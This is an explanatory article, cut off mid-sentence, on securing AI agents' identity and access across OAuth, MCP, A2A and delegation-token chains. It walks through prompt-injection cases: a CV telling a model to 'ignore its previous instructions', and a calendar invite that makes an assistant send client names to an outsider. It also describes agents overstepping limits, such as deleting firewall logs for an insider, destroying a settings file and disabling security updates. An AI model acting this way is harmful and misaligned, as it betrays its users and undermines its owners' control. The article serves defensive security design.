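# Securing AI Agents Across Systems That Do Not Interoperate, and Why Security Tools Lag Behind Deployment

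## How does a computer system decide what an AI agent may do?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human supervision. The tools are other programs, such as a calendar, a company database or a payment service. Most require a login, and many belong to a different organisation from the one that runs the agent. Securing an agent therefore largely means managing identity and access. Each service that receives a request has to establish which software sent it and on whose behalf, then decide whether to carry it out.

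Much of the technology used to decide what an AI agent may do is older than the agents. OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password, dates from 2012. Many agents now connect to tools and each other through two newer protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from 2024, and Agent2Agent (A2A), from 2025.

### Agents, scripts and service accounts

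A script that emails an employee the next day's appointments does the same thing every night. An administrator who reads its code knows which services it will contact and what it will request. Such a script usually runs under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Service accounts are one type of non-human identity, a term for accounts and credentials that belong to software.

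An agent can also hold a service account, and a single request from it may look exactly like one from the script, but the request comes about differently. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a cycle in which an agent takes instructions, gathers more context from other resources, processes the results, may act, and returns a response. The agent may repeat this cycle several times before it finishes. The model picks each step as it runs, so the same instruction can lead to different calls on different days.

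A user's instruction to an agent is often vague. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, points out that a button click or a completed form leaves a clear record of what the user wanted. Forwarding a long email thread to an agent with a one-line request leaves no such record, so the agent has to infer how much authority the request gives it. Text in the thread can also redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection.

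### Four jobs in one business trip

Suppose Dana, who works for a consulting firm, tells her AI agent to book a trip to Lisbon for a client meeting and to avoid conflicts with her other appointments. The agent has to read her calendar, which is on a service her employer controls, and then buy a flight and a hotel room from an outside travel company.

When the assistant contacts the calendar service, the service has to do four things. Identification gives the caller a name, such as "travel assistant, acting for Dana". Authentication checks the evidence for that name, such as a secret or a digital signature. Authorization then determines what the caller may do. For example, the assistant may be allowed to read appointments but not delete them. Audit records what happened and on whose authority, so that someone can reconstruct it later.

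Authentication for an agent covers both the agent and its user. South separates checking the agent software (is this really the travel assistant?) from checking the user and her wish to delegate (is this really Dana, and did she agree?). A service that combines these checks cannot give the assistant fewer rights than Dana has, and its log will record one identity instead of two.

### What the assistant carries: a password, a key or a token

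The crudest arrangement is for Dana to type her own password into the assistant. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), which defines OAuth, lists the problems with sharing passwords with outside applications. The application has to store the password, typically as readable text. The service has to keep accepting passwords despite their weaknesses. The application gets all of the user's access, and the user cannot limit how long that access lasts or which data it covers. Dana can cut off one application only by changing her password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposes the password and all the data it protects.

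According to a March 2026 submission to NIST on the OpenID Foundation (2026) website, users across industries now routinely give agents their passwords, API keys and session cookies. Once an agent logs in as a person, every audit log attributes its actions to that person. If a week of appointments disappears from Dana's calendar, an investigator cannot tell whether she or the assistant deleted them.

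An API key improves on this somewhat. It is a fixed secret string that lets whoever holds it use a service. The calendar service generates the key, and Dana or an administrator pastes it into the assistant's settings. The firm can give the assistant its own key and later cancel only that key, and some services can restrict a key to reading. But a key commonly stays valid until somebody remembers to cancel it, and a thief who copies it can do whatever the assistant could. Keys remain popular because they are quick to set up. A NIST post from August 2026 describes long-lived keys and tokens as often the fastest way to get a trial agent running.

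A key also doesn't show whether the user consented. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that static keys come with no standard procedure for a user to log in, agree to a request and link an account. The calendar service can check that the caller's key is valid, but not whether Dana agreed to anything.

### The OAuth steps

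OAuth supplies the missing procedure. It gives the program a credential separate from the user's and divides the work among four roles. Dana is the resource owner, the assistant is the client, and the calendar service is the resource server. The fourth role is the authorization server, which checks who Dana is, asks for her consent and issues access tokens. At her firm, the company's login system would probably fill this role. The most common sequence runs as follows.

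1. The assistant opens Dana's browser at the authorization server. The request contains the assistant's client identifier, the permissions it wants (here, to read the calendar) and the address to which the browser should return.
2. Dana logs in and decides whether to allow the access. Her password goes to the authorization server and never reaches the assistant.
3. If she agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code. Hardt recommends that a code last no more than ten minutes, and the client may use it only once.
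4. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server. The server checks that it issued the code to this client and for this return address, and replies with an access token.
5. The assistant attaches the token to its request to the calendar service, which checks the token and returns the appointments.

Exchanging a code for the token keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might see it. A later addition called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects the code. Before the first step, the assistant generates a random secret and sends only its SHA-256 hash, from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. It reveals the secret in the fourth step, so a thief who has intercepted only the code cannot exchange it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) reports that MCP has required PKCE since its November 2025 revision.

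Along with the access token, the authorization server may issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens with the same permissions or narrower ones. Dana does not have to approve each renewal, so her one click can give the assistant access for much longer than any single access token lasts. OAuth also lets a program that acts for no particular user, such as a nightly job for the whole firm, authenticate as itself. In that case, nobody sees a consent page.

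### What a token can and cannot express

Hardt leaves the format of the token open. It can be a meaningless string that the service looks up, or it can contain the relevant facts along with a signature. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, set out a common format for the signed kind in 2021. The main fields of Dana's token would look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Value in the example |
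|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The authorization server that created the token | The firm's login system |
| Subject | The person who granted access | Dana |
| Client | The application that received the token | The travel assistant |
| Audience | The service that should accept it | The calendar service |
| Scope | The permissions it carries | Read appointments |
| Expiry | The time at which it stops working | One hour after issue |

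The calendar service checks that the issuer is the one it expects, the audience field contains its own identifier, the token has not expired, and the signature matches the issuer's published key. Without the audience check, a dishonest calendar service could use Dana's token to access the firm's expenses system, which trusts the same issuer.

The service can make all these checks without contacting the authorization server. This is fast and convenient, but it weakens revocation, the withdrawal of authority before it expires. None of the checks that Bertocci requires would detect that a token has been cancelled, so a cancelled token can keep working until it expires. A short lifetime limits the damage, but the format sets no maximum. The sample token in Bertocci's document is valid for about 245 days, while the one in Hardt's lasts an hour. Both lifetimes are permissible, though the tokens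 are only illustrations.

Scope is the most loosely defined of the fields. Each authorization server defines its own scope strings, so "calendar.read" at one company may correspond to "appointments:view" at another, or have no equivalent. An ordinary scope also doesn't restrict the purpose of access. Dana wanted help with one trip, but her token lets the assistant read her calendar for any reason until the token expires. Dissanayaka observes that OAuth captures consent once, when the user grants access, but the agent may rely on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways the user never imagined.

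### Workload identity

The client field in Dana's token identifies an application, but not the particular copy of it running on a particular machine. Workload identity addresses this by giving each running program its own cryptographic identity. The best-known open standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server that signs the identities and keeps a register of the conditions a program must meet to receive one. A helper program on each machine, also called an agent, delivers them. Each identity is a certificate or a token, and SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it. These credentials last an hour by default, according to the *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project,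 so a stolen one soon stops working and nobody has to paste a permanent secret into a settings page. Workload identity proves which program is calling but not that Dana agreed to anything, so the assistant still needs her token. It also depends on control of the machines involved, so South doubts that it carries over to organisations that share no infrastructure.

### How agents reach tools and other agents

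MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives AI applications a common way to connect to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that Dana sees. It passes material to the AI model and handles her consent. For each outside connection, the host creates a client that communicates with exactly one server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. The one for Dana's calendar might offer "list appointments" and "create appointment". The host keeps the full conversation, and the design is meant to prevent each server from seeing it or looking into other servers.

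A server can run on Dana's own computer or over the web. For the web case, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the MCP client the OAuth client and the MCP server the resource server. When the assistant first calls without a token, the server rejects the call and points the assistant to a document that names the right authorization server. This lets two programs with no earlier relationship start the OAuth steps. Authorization is optional in MCP, but a server that follows this part of the specification must reject any token issued for a different service.

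A2A is used when the other party is also an agent. Google published it in April 2025, and by April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. Suppose the travel company runs a booking agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how the protocol would work. The company publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed place on its web domain that gives the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. Dana's assistant reads the card and sends a message asking for two nights in Lisbon, arriving on the Tuesday. The booking agent can answer at once or open a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a state such as "working", "completed" or "failed". It returns the itinerary as an artifact, A2A's word for the product of a task. The assistant can follow the state of the task but cannot see the booking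 agent's model, memory or tools.

### Two senses of interoperability

At this point the assistant and the booking agent have communication interoperability, meaning they can exchange requests and results even though different companies built them. Security interoperability, which the trip to Lisbon doesn't require, is the further ability to check each other's identities, permissions, revocations and logs.

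According to the A2A project's 2025 documentation, the protocol's messages contain no information about the identity of the user or the client. Credentials travel with the web connection, and the assistant has to obtain them outside the protocol. If it presents a token from Dana's firm, the travel company can check the signature only if it knows the firm as an issuer, and should accept the token only if it has some reason to trust the firm. The assistant has a similar difficulty deciding whether to trust the travel company. A signature on the agent card can show that nobody has altered the card, but Ghumare stresses that whether to trust the organisation behind the signing key is a separate decision.

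Permissions are harder. Dana's firm might let the assistant spend up to $800 on a trip, but the travel company's system may have no scope string for a spending limit, or may define one differently. A2A lets the booking agent pause a task and ask for authorization, but by design the specification does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes. AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out this gap because it offers an identity system to fill it, but its description is precise enough to check against the specification.

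Suppose Dana leaves the firm on Friday and her employer closes her account that afternoon. The calendar service can refuse the assistant as soon as her last token expires. But the travel company won't know she has left unless there is some way to notify it, and until then the assistant may still be able to change her bookings. If a dispute follows, the firm's log may contain Dana's approval of a trip, while the travel company's log contains an entry that a particular client completed a particular task. Even if both records are accurate, an investigator still needs a reliable way to link them.

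The calendar half of the example is much easier because one employer controls the login system, the calendar service and the rules for both. According to South, existing OAuth methods work well when one organisation is in charge and the user is present, but they may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries or work unattended. NIST has started with the easier half. Booth and colleagues limit their proposed project to agents inside enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

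## Why do access controls built for people and ordinary programs fit agents badly?

Agents that work only inside one company are easier to secure, but companies often secure even these badly. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, criticises five common practices. People lend agents their own logins, give them long-lived keys, run them under a local user account, rely on a human to approve their actions, and grant them more access than their work requires. The post treats these mostly as old identity management faults and names existing remedies, some more complete than others.

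### Shared logins and long-lived keys

Some companies let agents log in as employees, even for sensitive work, which makes it harder to tell from the audit log whether the employee or the agent acted. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) gives examples from its members' experience. Private equity firms have assistants that log in to email and document systems as a partner to research planned mergers, and insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. Sharing logins also weakens tools for spotting stolen accounts, because they rely on each login belonging to one person with fairly steady habits. Once an agent opens hundreds of files an hour under an employee's login, it is hard to detect a thief who does the same.

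NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. Inside a company, SPIFFE and OAuth can already do much of this. It is harder for consumer services, because a shop does not control its customers' agents and may not notice an agent that logs in with a customer's password. The standards body FIDO is exploring credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage.

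Anyone who copies a long-lived key or an ordinary token can use it, and people often leave them in readable form in configuration files and logs. Agents increase the risk because they carry keys across many tools, and an attacker may be able to trick an agent into revealing one. Members of the OpenID Foundation group have seen companies store four-month tokens for agents to use. The group thinks most agents' tokens should expire within minutes.

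The remedy is a short-lived token that works at only one service and carries few permissions. NIST also points to DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession), in which a program proves with each request that it holds a particular private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But companies can't always follow this advice. In March 2026 most AI providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key for direct access to their models, according to the OpenID Foundation. A company that wanted to keep these keys away from its agents had to build a gateway between the agents and the model.

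### Local accounts and human approval

Many developers run a coding agent on their own laptop, under their own user account. The developer doesn't have to give the agent a password, because it inherits the account's access, including to local files and browser sessions logged in to company systems. The computer attributes the agent's commands to the developer, and the company may have no central record that the agent exists. NIST recommends running the agent's code in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, where it can access little else. It also recommends hardening the harness, the software that surrounds the model and carries out its tool calls. The OpenID Foundation proposes that local agents request company data under their own workload identity instead of reusing the employee's session.

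Human approval may work as a safeguard for rare, serious actions, but an agent can perform hundreds or thousands of actions in a session. If Dana's travel assistant asked her to approve 300 of them and she took ten seconds on each, she would spend 50 minutes approving a trip she could have booked herself. In practice, people start clicking "allow" without reading, a habit known as consent fatigue, so an approval in the log becomes poor evidence that anyone agreed to the action. Attackers already exploit a version of this habit against human logins by sending a victim one login prompt after another until the victim approves one.

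MCP's elicitation feature, which requests more information from the user midway through a task, carries another risk because someone dishonest could use it to ask for a password. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. To address consent fatigue, NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions before the agent starts, but it concedes that standards for human approval may not exist yet. The OpenID Foundation prefers rules that people set in advance and the authorization system enforces. Both approaches reduce the number of prompts, but they require someone to predict what the agent will need.

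### Broad access and least privilege

The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, is that a program should have only the authority its task requires. Organisations were bad at following this principle long before agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated scripts for tasks such as testing software, in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. Excess permissions persist partly because their holders seldom use them. An employee who could delete the customer database usually has no reason to try and may not know that she can, whereas an agent that meets an obstacle may try every way around it that its permissions allow.

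NIST names several standards for narrowing access. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request something specific, such as a single payment of a stated amount, where an ordinary scope might cover all payments. Transaction Tokens carry the details of a request along a chain of calls, so each step can pass on less authority. AuthZEN gives services a common way to consult a separate policy system before they allow a call. All of these can enforce a narrow permission, but someone must first work out what that permission should be.

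The nightly script's code shows which permissions it needs, but whoever sets permissions for Dana's assistant has to guess. Booking a trip to Lisbon seems to require only reading her calendar and buying a flight and a room, but the assistant may also have to move an internal meeting if it clashes with the only available flight. The assistant gets stuck if it can't edit the calendar, but permission to edit lets it change any appointment on every trip, including the many trips that don't require any changes.

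Developers commonly avoid the problem by granting agents all access at the start. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream systems authorize an agent once per session and show the model every tool on the connected servers. Letting a model choose permissions doesn't reliably help. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark by Yan and colleagues in which coding agents frequently left out permissions a task needed and included others it didn't.

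Access controls fit agents badly partly because people give agents vague instructions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tests a system that derives exact permissions from the wording of a task. The researchers had to rewrite tasks from an existing benchmark for the test, because a phrase such as "necessary channels" does not specify which channels the user means. The system is supposed to block calls based on the vague wording and allow those based on the rewritten wording. That is safe, but most people's instructions are closer to the vague wording.

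Permissions also have to be narrow in several respects at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what details go into the call (such as the recipient or amount), how much data comes back, and what authority a sub-agent receives. An assistant with a sensible set of tools can still send a payment to the wrong person. The survey adds that the field has no agreed way to judge such controls, and that a fair test would count wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

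Agents also often choose tools with more privilege than a task requires. In tests across 544 scenarios, cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a weaker one would have sufficed. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) gives the example of a task that could be completed with either a tool that edits one record or a tool that edits the entire database. Earlier work had found that agents use the powerful tool more often after a failure, and that an instruction to follow least privilege then helps only slightly. Labelling each tool with its level of privilege worked better, reducing premature use of powerful tools in every model that showed the problem at a measurable rate. Irrelevant labels in the same format did not have this effect, so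 some of the overreach comes from missing information. However, labels don't restrict access, and an agent may ignore them to finish its task.

Tighter limits are feasible, at least for familiar work. *PRISM* learns roles from records of past tasks and assigns each new task to a role before it starts. This cut the permissions per role by 78.3% and reduced the potential damage from a hijacked agent to 15.9% of what full access would allow. The agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. Because *PRISM* learns from past tasks, it is presumably weakest on unusual ones, where people might most want an agent to improvise.

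### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An agent with well-chosen permissions can still use them for the wrong person. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The developer intended the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden sentence as an instruction.

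Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to read, such as a CV, as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make a model favour the developer's instructions, and markers can show it which part is data, but neither guarantees that it will ignore instructions in the data. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

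Suppose Dana lets her assistant create appointments as well as read them, so that it can add her flights. An outsider sends her a meeting invitation with an instruction in the description to create a new appointment, copy the week's client names into it, and invite an outside address. The assistant reads the invitation while checking for conflicts and follows the instruction.

The assistant's token passes all of the calendar service's checks and lets the assistant create appointments, so the client names go to the outsider. A shorter lifetime or a DPoP signature would make no difference, since nobody has stolen the token. The request comes from Dana's assistant, but the token doesn't show whose idea it was.

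Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a runnable form, had permission to write in its own directory to save usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user told the compiler to write some output to a file and gave the billing file's name. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, and the compiler had no way to specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's.

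Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not provide one for the billing file because he had none. This works well for a compiler because its code fixes which capability it uses for which purpose. An agent could hold separate credentials too, but the model would choose between them after reading text that an attacker may have written. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. One simple rule he mentions for limiting the harm is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, Dana's assistant could not create appointments while handling an outsider's invitation, which would make it safer but less useful.

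An agent can misuse its access on someone else's behalf without any hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

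Agents may also serve many people at once. Hardy's compiler had two sources of authority, while an assistant in a twelve-person chat channel may act for twelve people with different permissions. OAuth is designed for one person to grant access to one program, and the OpenID Foundation notes that current frameworks have no way to represent the group. Letting the assistant use anything that any member can would give the most junior member the most senior one's access, but limiting it to what all twelve share may leave it unable to do much.

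### Kantara's separate risk framework

The Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that works on digital identity, encountered a similar problem after a group of its members compiled a list of risks for digital credentials in early 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the group had planned to extend the list to agents but decided that agents needed their own. Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026) describes the two sets of risks as distinct but overlapping, mainly in how holders keep and present credentials.

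Access controls fit agents badly partly because of how agents are created. A company normally checks who a new employee is before opening an account, but there is no standard process for issuing credentials to an agent. Someone can also copy an agent many times quickly, and each copy may exist for only seconds, so the company has to grant and withdraw permissions just as fast. If the copies share one credential, the company can't cut off a misbehaving copy without stopping the others.

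An agent's account can also stay open after the agent finishes its work. The personnel department usually tells the IT department when an employee leaves, but there may be no equivalent notice for an agent. This can leave an orphaned identity whose credentials an attacker can still use.

The last reason is what Kantara calls identity drift. A company might approve an agent to summarise expense reports, then give it a stronger model, a longer memory and a payment tool. The agent can now do different things, but its name and level of trust stay the same. Drift seems more specific to agents than the other reasons. Forgotten service accounts are an old problem, and SPIFFE can already give each running copy a separate identity that soon expires. Ordinary software also changes, but an administrator can compare the old code with the new. They can't compare models this way, and even a change to an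 agent's standing instructions can alter its behaviour without altering its identity.

Kantara's draft document lists risks without scoring their likelihood or severity. It supports the claim that specialists found human identity a poor template for agents, but it doesn't show how much harm results.

### Old problems or new ones?

NIST argues that agents create new problems, but that the solutions will rest on practices identity specialists have refined for years. The six agencies also advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. Many of the failures above fit this view. Giving Dana's assistant a separate identity would show whether she or the assistant deleted an appointment. A thief could do little with a short-lived token bound to a private key. The patching agent could not have deleted the firewall logs if it had acted with the insider's permissions,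 or if it had been able to write only where patches belong.

Critics, including an unnamed reader commenting on NIST's post, answer that permissions limit what an agent can reach, but not what it does there. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) offers better evidence for this than the comment does. It studies harmless tasks, with no attacker, in which agents take steps that serve the goal but that the user never approved. In one example, three of four coding agents destroyed an old settings file. Coding agents generally need permission to change and delete project files, so a permission broad enough for the job also allows this mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause restarts.

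Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Biometric Update's *AI agents operating continuously at machine speed are breaking human-centric IAM* summarises a report by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, which warns that agents combine legitimate permissions in unintended ways and so bypass established controls. Ping Identity, which sells a product for this problem, commissioned the report. Still, the calendar example fits the warning, since reading client names and inviting guests are both ordinary tasks for an assistant.

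Prompt injection gives some support to both positions, because permissions don't stop it but do determine how much an attacker gains. That is a strong reason to keep permissions narrow. The two sides also disagree less than they first appear to. In October 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues set out ten principles for NIST in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that these include keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which suggests they don't consider existing controls sufficient either.

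When permissions are kept separate from the model's decisions, a hijacked model cannot override a rule, but someone still has to write the rule. Dana's firm could forbid its assistants to invite outside addresses, and the calendar service could then refuse the outsider's request every time. It would be much harder to write a rule that lets a coding agent delete the files a developer no longer wants but not the ones she wants to keep.

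## What breaks when an agent's authority crosses from one organisation to another?

A company that writes good rules for its agents may depend on other companies to enforce them. Suppose Dana's firm, company A, lets her travel assistant spend up to $800 on the Lisbon trip. The assistant authorises the booking agent of a travel company, B, to spend up to $500 of that, on flights only. B's agent finds a flight for $430 and calls a payment tool run by a third company, C, which must decide whether to charge A.

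If C believes whatever B's agent sends, a compromised agent could change the limit from $500 to $5,000. It could replace Dana's name with her colleague Omar's, so his travel budget pays for her flight. It could also hand the job to a fare broker that A has banned and leave the broker out of the record. In each case, C would receive a well-formed request from a company it knows.

The three companies share no login system that C could query. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to agent frameworks having no shared starting point for trust, since each identifies agents in its own way.

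### Seven parts of the problem

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out what a company in C's position would need. It is a problem statement submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It divides the problem into seven parts and derives ten requirements, R1 to R10.

| Part of the problem | What company C needs | Requirements |
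|---|---|---|
| Recursive delegation | Proof that nobody passed on more authority than they had | R1 |
| Organisational boundary | A way to verify authority from A without a prior agreement between A and C | R2 |
| Verification without a callback | Enough information to decide without contacting A during the call | R3 |
| The principal | Proof that the request is still on Dana's behalf, and that she may use the account it charges | R5, R6 |
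| Revocation | Genuine notice that A has withdrawn its permission, and a limit on how old that notice may be | R7 |
| Joint audit | Records that fit together with those of A and B | R8 |
| Human approval | Evidence, if A demands it, that a person approved this exact payment | R10 |

R4 requires proof of possession, the kind of check DPoP performs. R9 calls for a solution that works with the formats and protocols agents already use.

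Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism lets C verify such a chain locally while also supporting revocation and joint audit. The document is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. Reece also has a stake in the requirements. *Morgan Reece's Statement about IPR related to draft-reece-wimse-cross-org-delegation* (2026) discloses a pending patent related to them and offers a royalty-free licence. The requirements are still a useful checklist, and several designers have already graded their own work against them.

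### Authority that can only shrink

R1 is the rule of attenuation, under which each step of a delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. Let P₀ be the set of actions that A allows the assistant, P₁ the set that the assistant passes to B's agent, and P₂ the set in a token that B's agent makes for this one payment. The rule is then

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

or, for a chain of any length, Pᵢ ⊆ Pᵢ₋₁ at every step.

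Software needs a precise test for this. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, another individual draft, proposes one to satisfy R1. A child token's authority is within its parent's only if:

- the parent covers every permission in the child, so "travel.*" covers "travel.flights.buy" but not "travelcard.charge";
- every limit in the parent also appears in the child and is at least as strict;
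- the child expires no later than the parent; and
- the child does not raise the maximum length of the chain.

A missing limit counts as no limit, so if B's agent makes a token for buying flights but omits the $500 cap, C must reject it, even though flights are a narrower category than travel. C must also reject a token that contains a type of limit it doesn't recognise. This is safe, but it means two companies' agents can't do business until the companies agree on a vocabulary for limits.

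Attenuation also doesn't enforce a total budget. The assistant could pass $500 to B for flights and another $500 to a hotel agent. Each grant is within the $800 limit, but together they come to $1,000. Asor's format does not limit how many children a token can have. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a similar design in which a budget is a ceiling for each token, so an agent could also spend the same $500 twice unless other software keeps count. Several payment companies would all have to consult the same running total, which requires the kind of shared service that offline tokens are meant to avoid.

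### What token exchange can and cannot prove

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines an existing way to pass authority along in OAuth. B's agent sends an authorization server the token it received, which represents Dana, and may add a second token representing itself. The server checks them and returns a new token for C.

The new token can name only Dana, in which case C cannot distinguish B's agent from her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. Under the alternative, delegation, the token names both. Its main fields might look like this:

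```
"sub": "dana@company-a.example",
"scope": "flights.buy",
"act": {
  "sub": "booking-agent.company-b.example",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant.company-a.example" }
}
```

The outer "act" field names the current actor, and the one nested inside it names an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as informational only, so C must base its decision on the main fields and the current actor. If the inner field named the banned fare broker, C could not refuse the payment for that reason and still follow the standard.

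The token also doesn't show what authority the assistant started with. C sees the final scope but can't confirm that it falls within what A granted. A's server may have checked this, and within one company a service can reasonably rely on that check. But Jones and colleagues leave the trust model open, so C needs its own reason to trust A's server.

The standard also doesn't require the server to check that the two tokens it receives come from the same job. A compromised agent might pair Dana's token with an actor token from another customer's booking and obtain a properly signed record of a delegation that never happened. An optional field naming who may act for Dana reduces this risk. Cancelling Dana's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them.

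Engineers from Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and two other companies want to make the list of actors reliable. Their paper, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), defines six ways to preserve and check the list across successive token exchanges. Some disclose only part of the list. B may have a good commercial reason to conceal its suppliers, but C may then be unable to tell a confidential supplier from a banned one.

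Even with a reliable list, every exchange requires a call to the authorization server. Niyikiza (2026) objects in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* that the whole chain then depends on that server being available.

### Letting C check the whole chain

The alternative is to let whoever holds a token make a narrower one without contacting a server. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, do this with a secret key, and *CAPMAS* (2026) applies them to agents. They use HMAC, a function that combines a key and a piece of text into a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. In simplified form:

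sig₀ = HMAC(secret, token identifier)

sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "flights only, at most $500")

The assistant holds sig₀ and can add the restriction. B's agent receives only sig₁, so it can add further restrictions but can't remove this one. A service checks the token by repeating the calculation from the beginning, which requires the secret. This works inside one company, but C would need A's secret to check the token, and could then use the secret to create any token.

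Public-key signatures avoid this, because A signs with a private key and C needs only the matching public key. In Asor's design, each later token also contains a SHA-256 hash of its parent. Suppose C receives A's $800 token, the assistant's $500 token and a $430 token from B's agent. It would then:

1. check every signature, using A's public key for the first token;
2. recompute the hash of each parent and compare it with the one in the child, so that nobody can attach a child to a more generous parent;
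3. check each token's position and the length of the chain;
4. confirm that each token's authority is within its parent's;
5. check that no token has expired and that no child outlasts its parent;
6. make B's agent prove, using DPoP, that it holds the private key named in the last token;
7. look up the tokens in a stored list of revoked ones; and
8. confirm that the last token permits this payment.

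If B's agent changed the amount in the assistant's token to $5,000, the signature would no longer match. If it instead wrote $5,000 in its own token, the comparison with the parent token would fail.

Asor's steps would not detect that Dana had been replaced with Omar, because they do not check that the principal stays the same along the chain. An implementer would have to add that check. The steps also don't specify who must sign each later token. *SentinelAgent* (2026) has a stricter definition, in which a chain must begin with a human user and the recipient of each token must be the sender of the next. Under that rule, a fare broker that B left out of the record could not present the chain as its own. B's agent could still send Dana's details to the broker privately and then call C itself, and the chain would not show this because it records only who passed on authority.

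C has to see the $800 token to check the $500 one. Narrowing a token doesn't cancel the original, so a participant named Neil asked Niyikiza on the OAuth mailing list in June 2026 what would prevent an agent from reusing a parent token like this. Asor's remedy is to keep lifetimes short and tie every token to its holder's private key, so that C would have a copy of the $800 token but couldn't use it.

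The hashes could also help in a dispute. If A, B and C each log the hash of the same action, an investigator can match their records. *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) cautions that matching hashes only link the records and don't make the evidence sufficient.

### How long revoked authority keeps working

Suppose A closes Dana's account on Friday and revokes her assistant's token. Reece wants C to be able to decide without contacting A during each call, because a callback adds delay, fails when A's servers are down, and reveals to A where and when its agents are acting. C therefore relies on a revocation list it downloaded earlier.

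If C downloaded the list just before the revocation and keeps it for five minutes, an agent that makes 20 calls a second can make 20 × 300 = 6,000 more calls. If the $500 limit applies to each call and nobody tracks the total, those calls could in principle authorise $3 million in payments. More generally:

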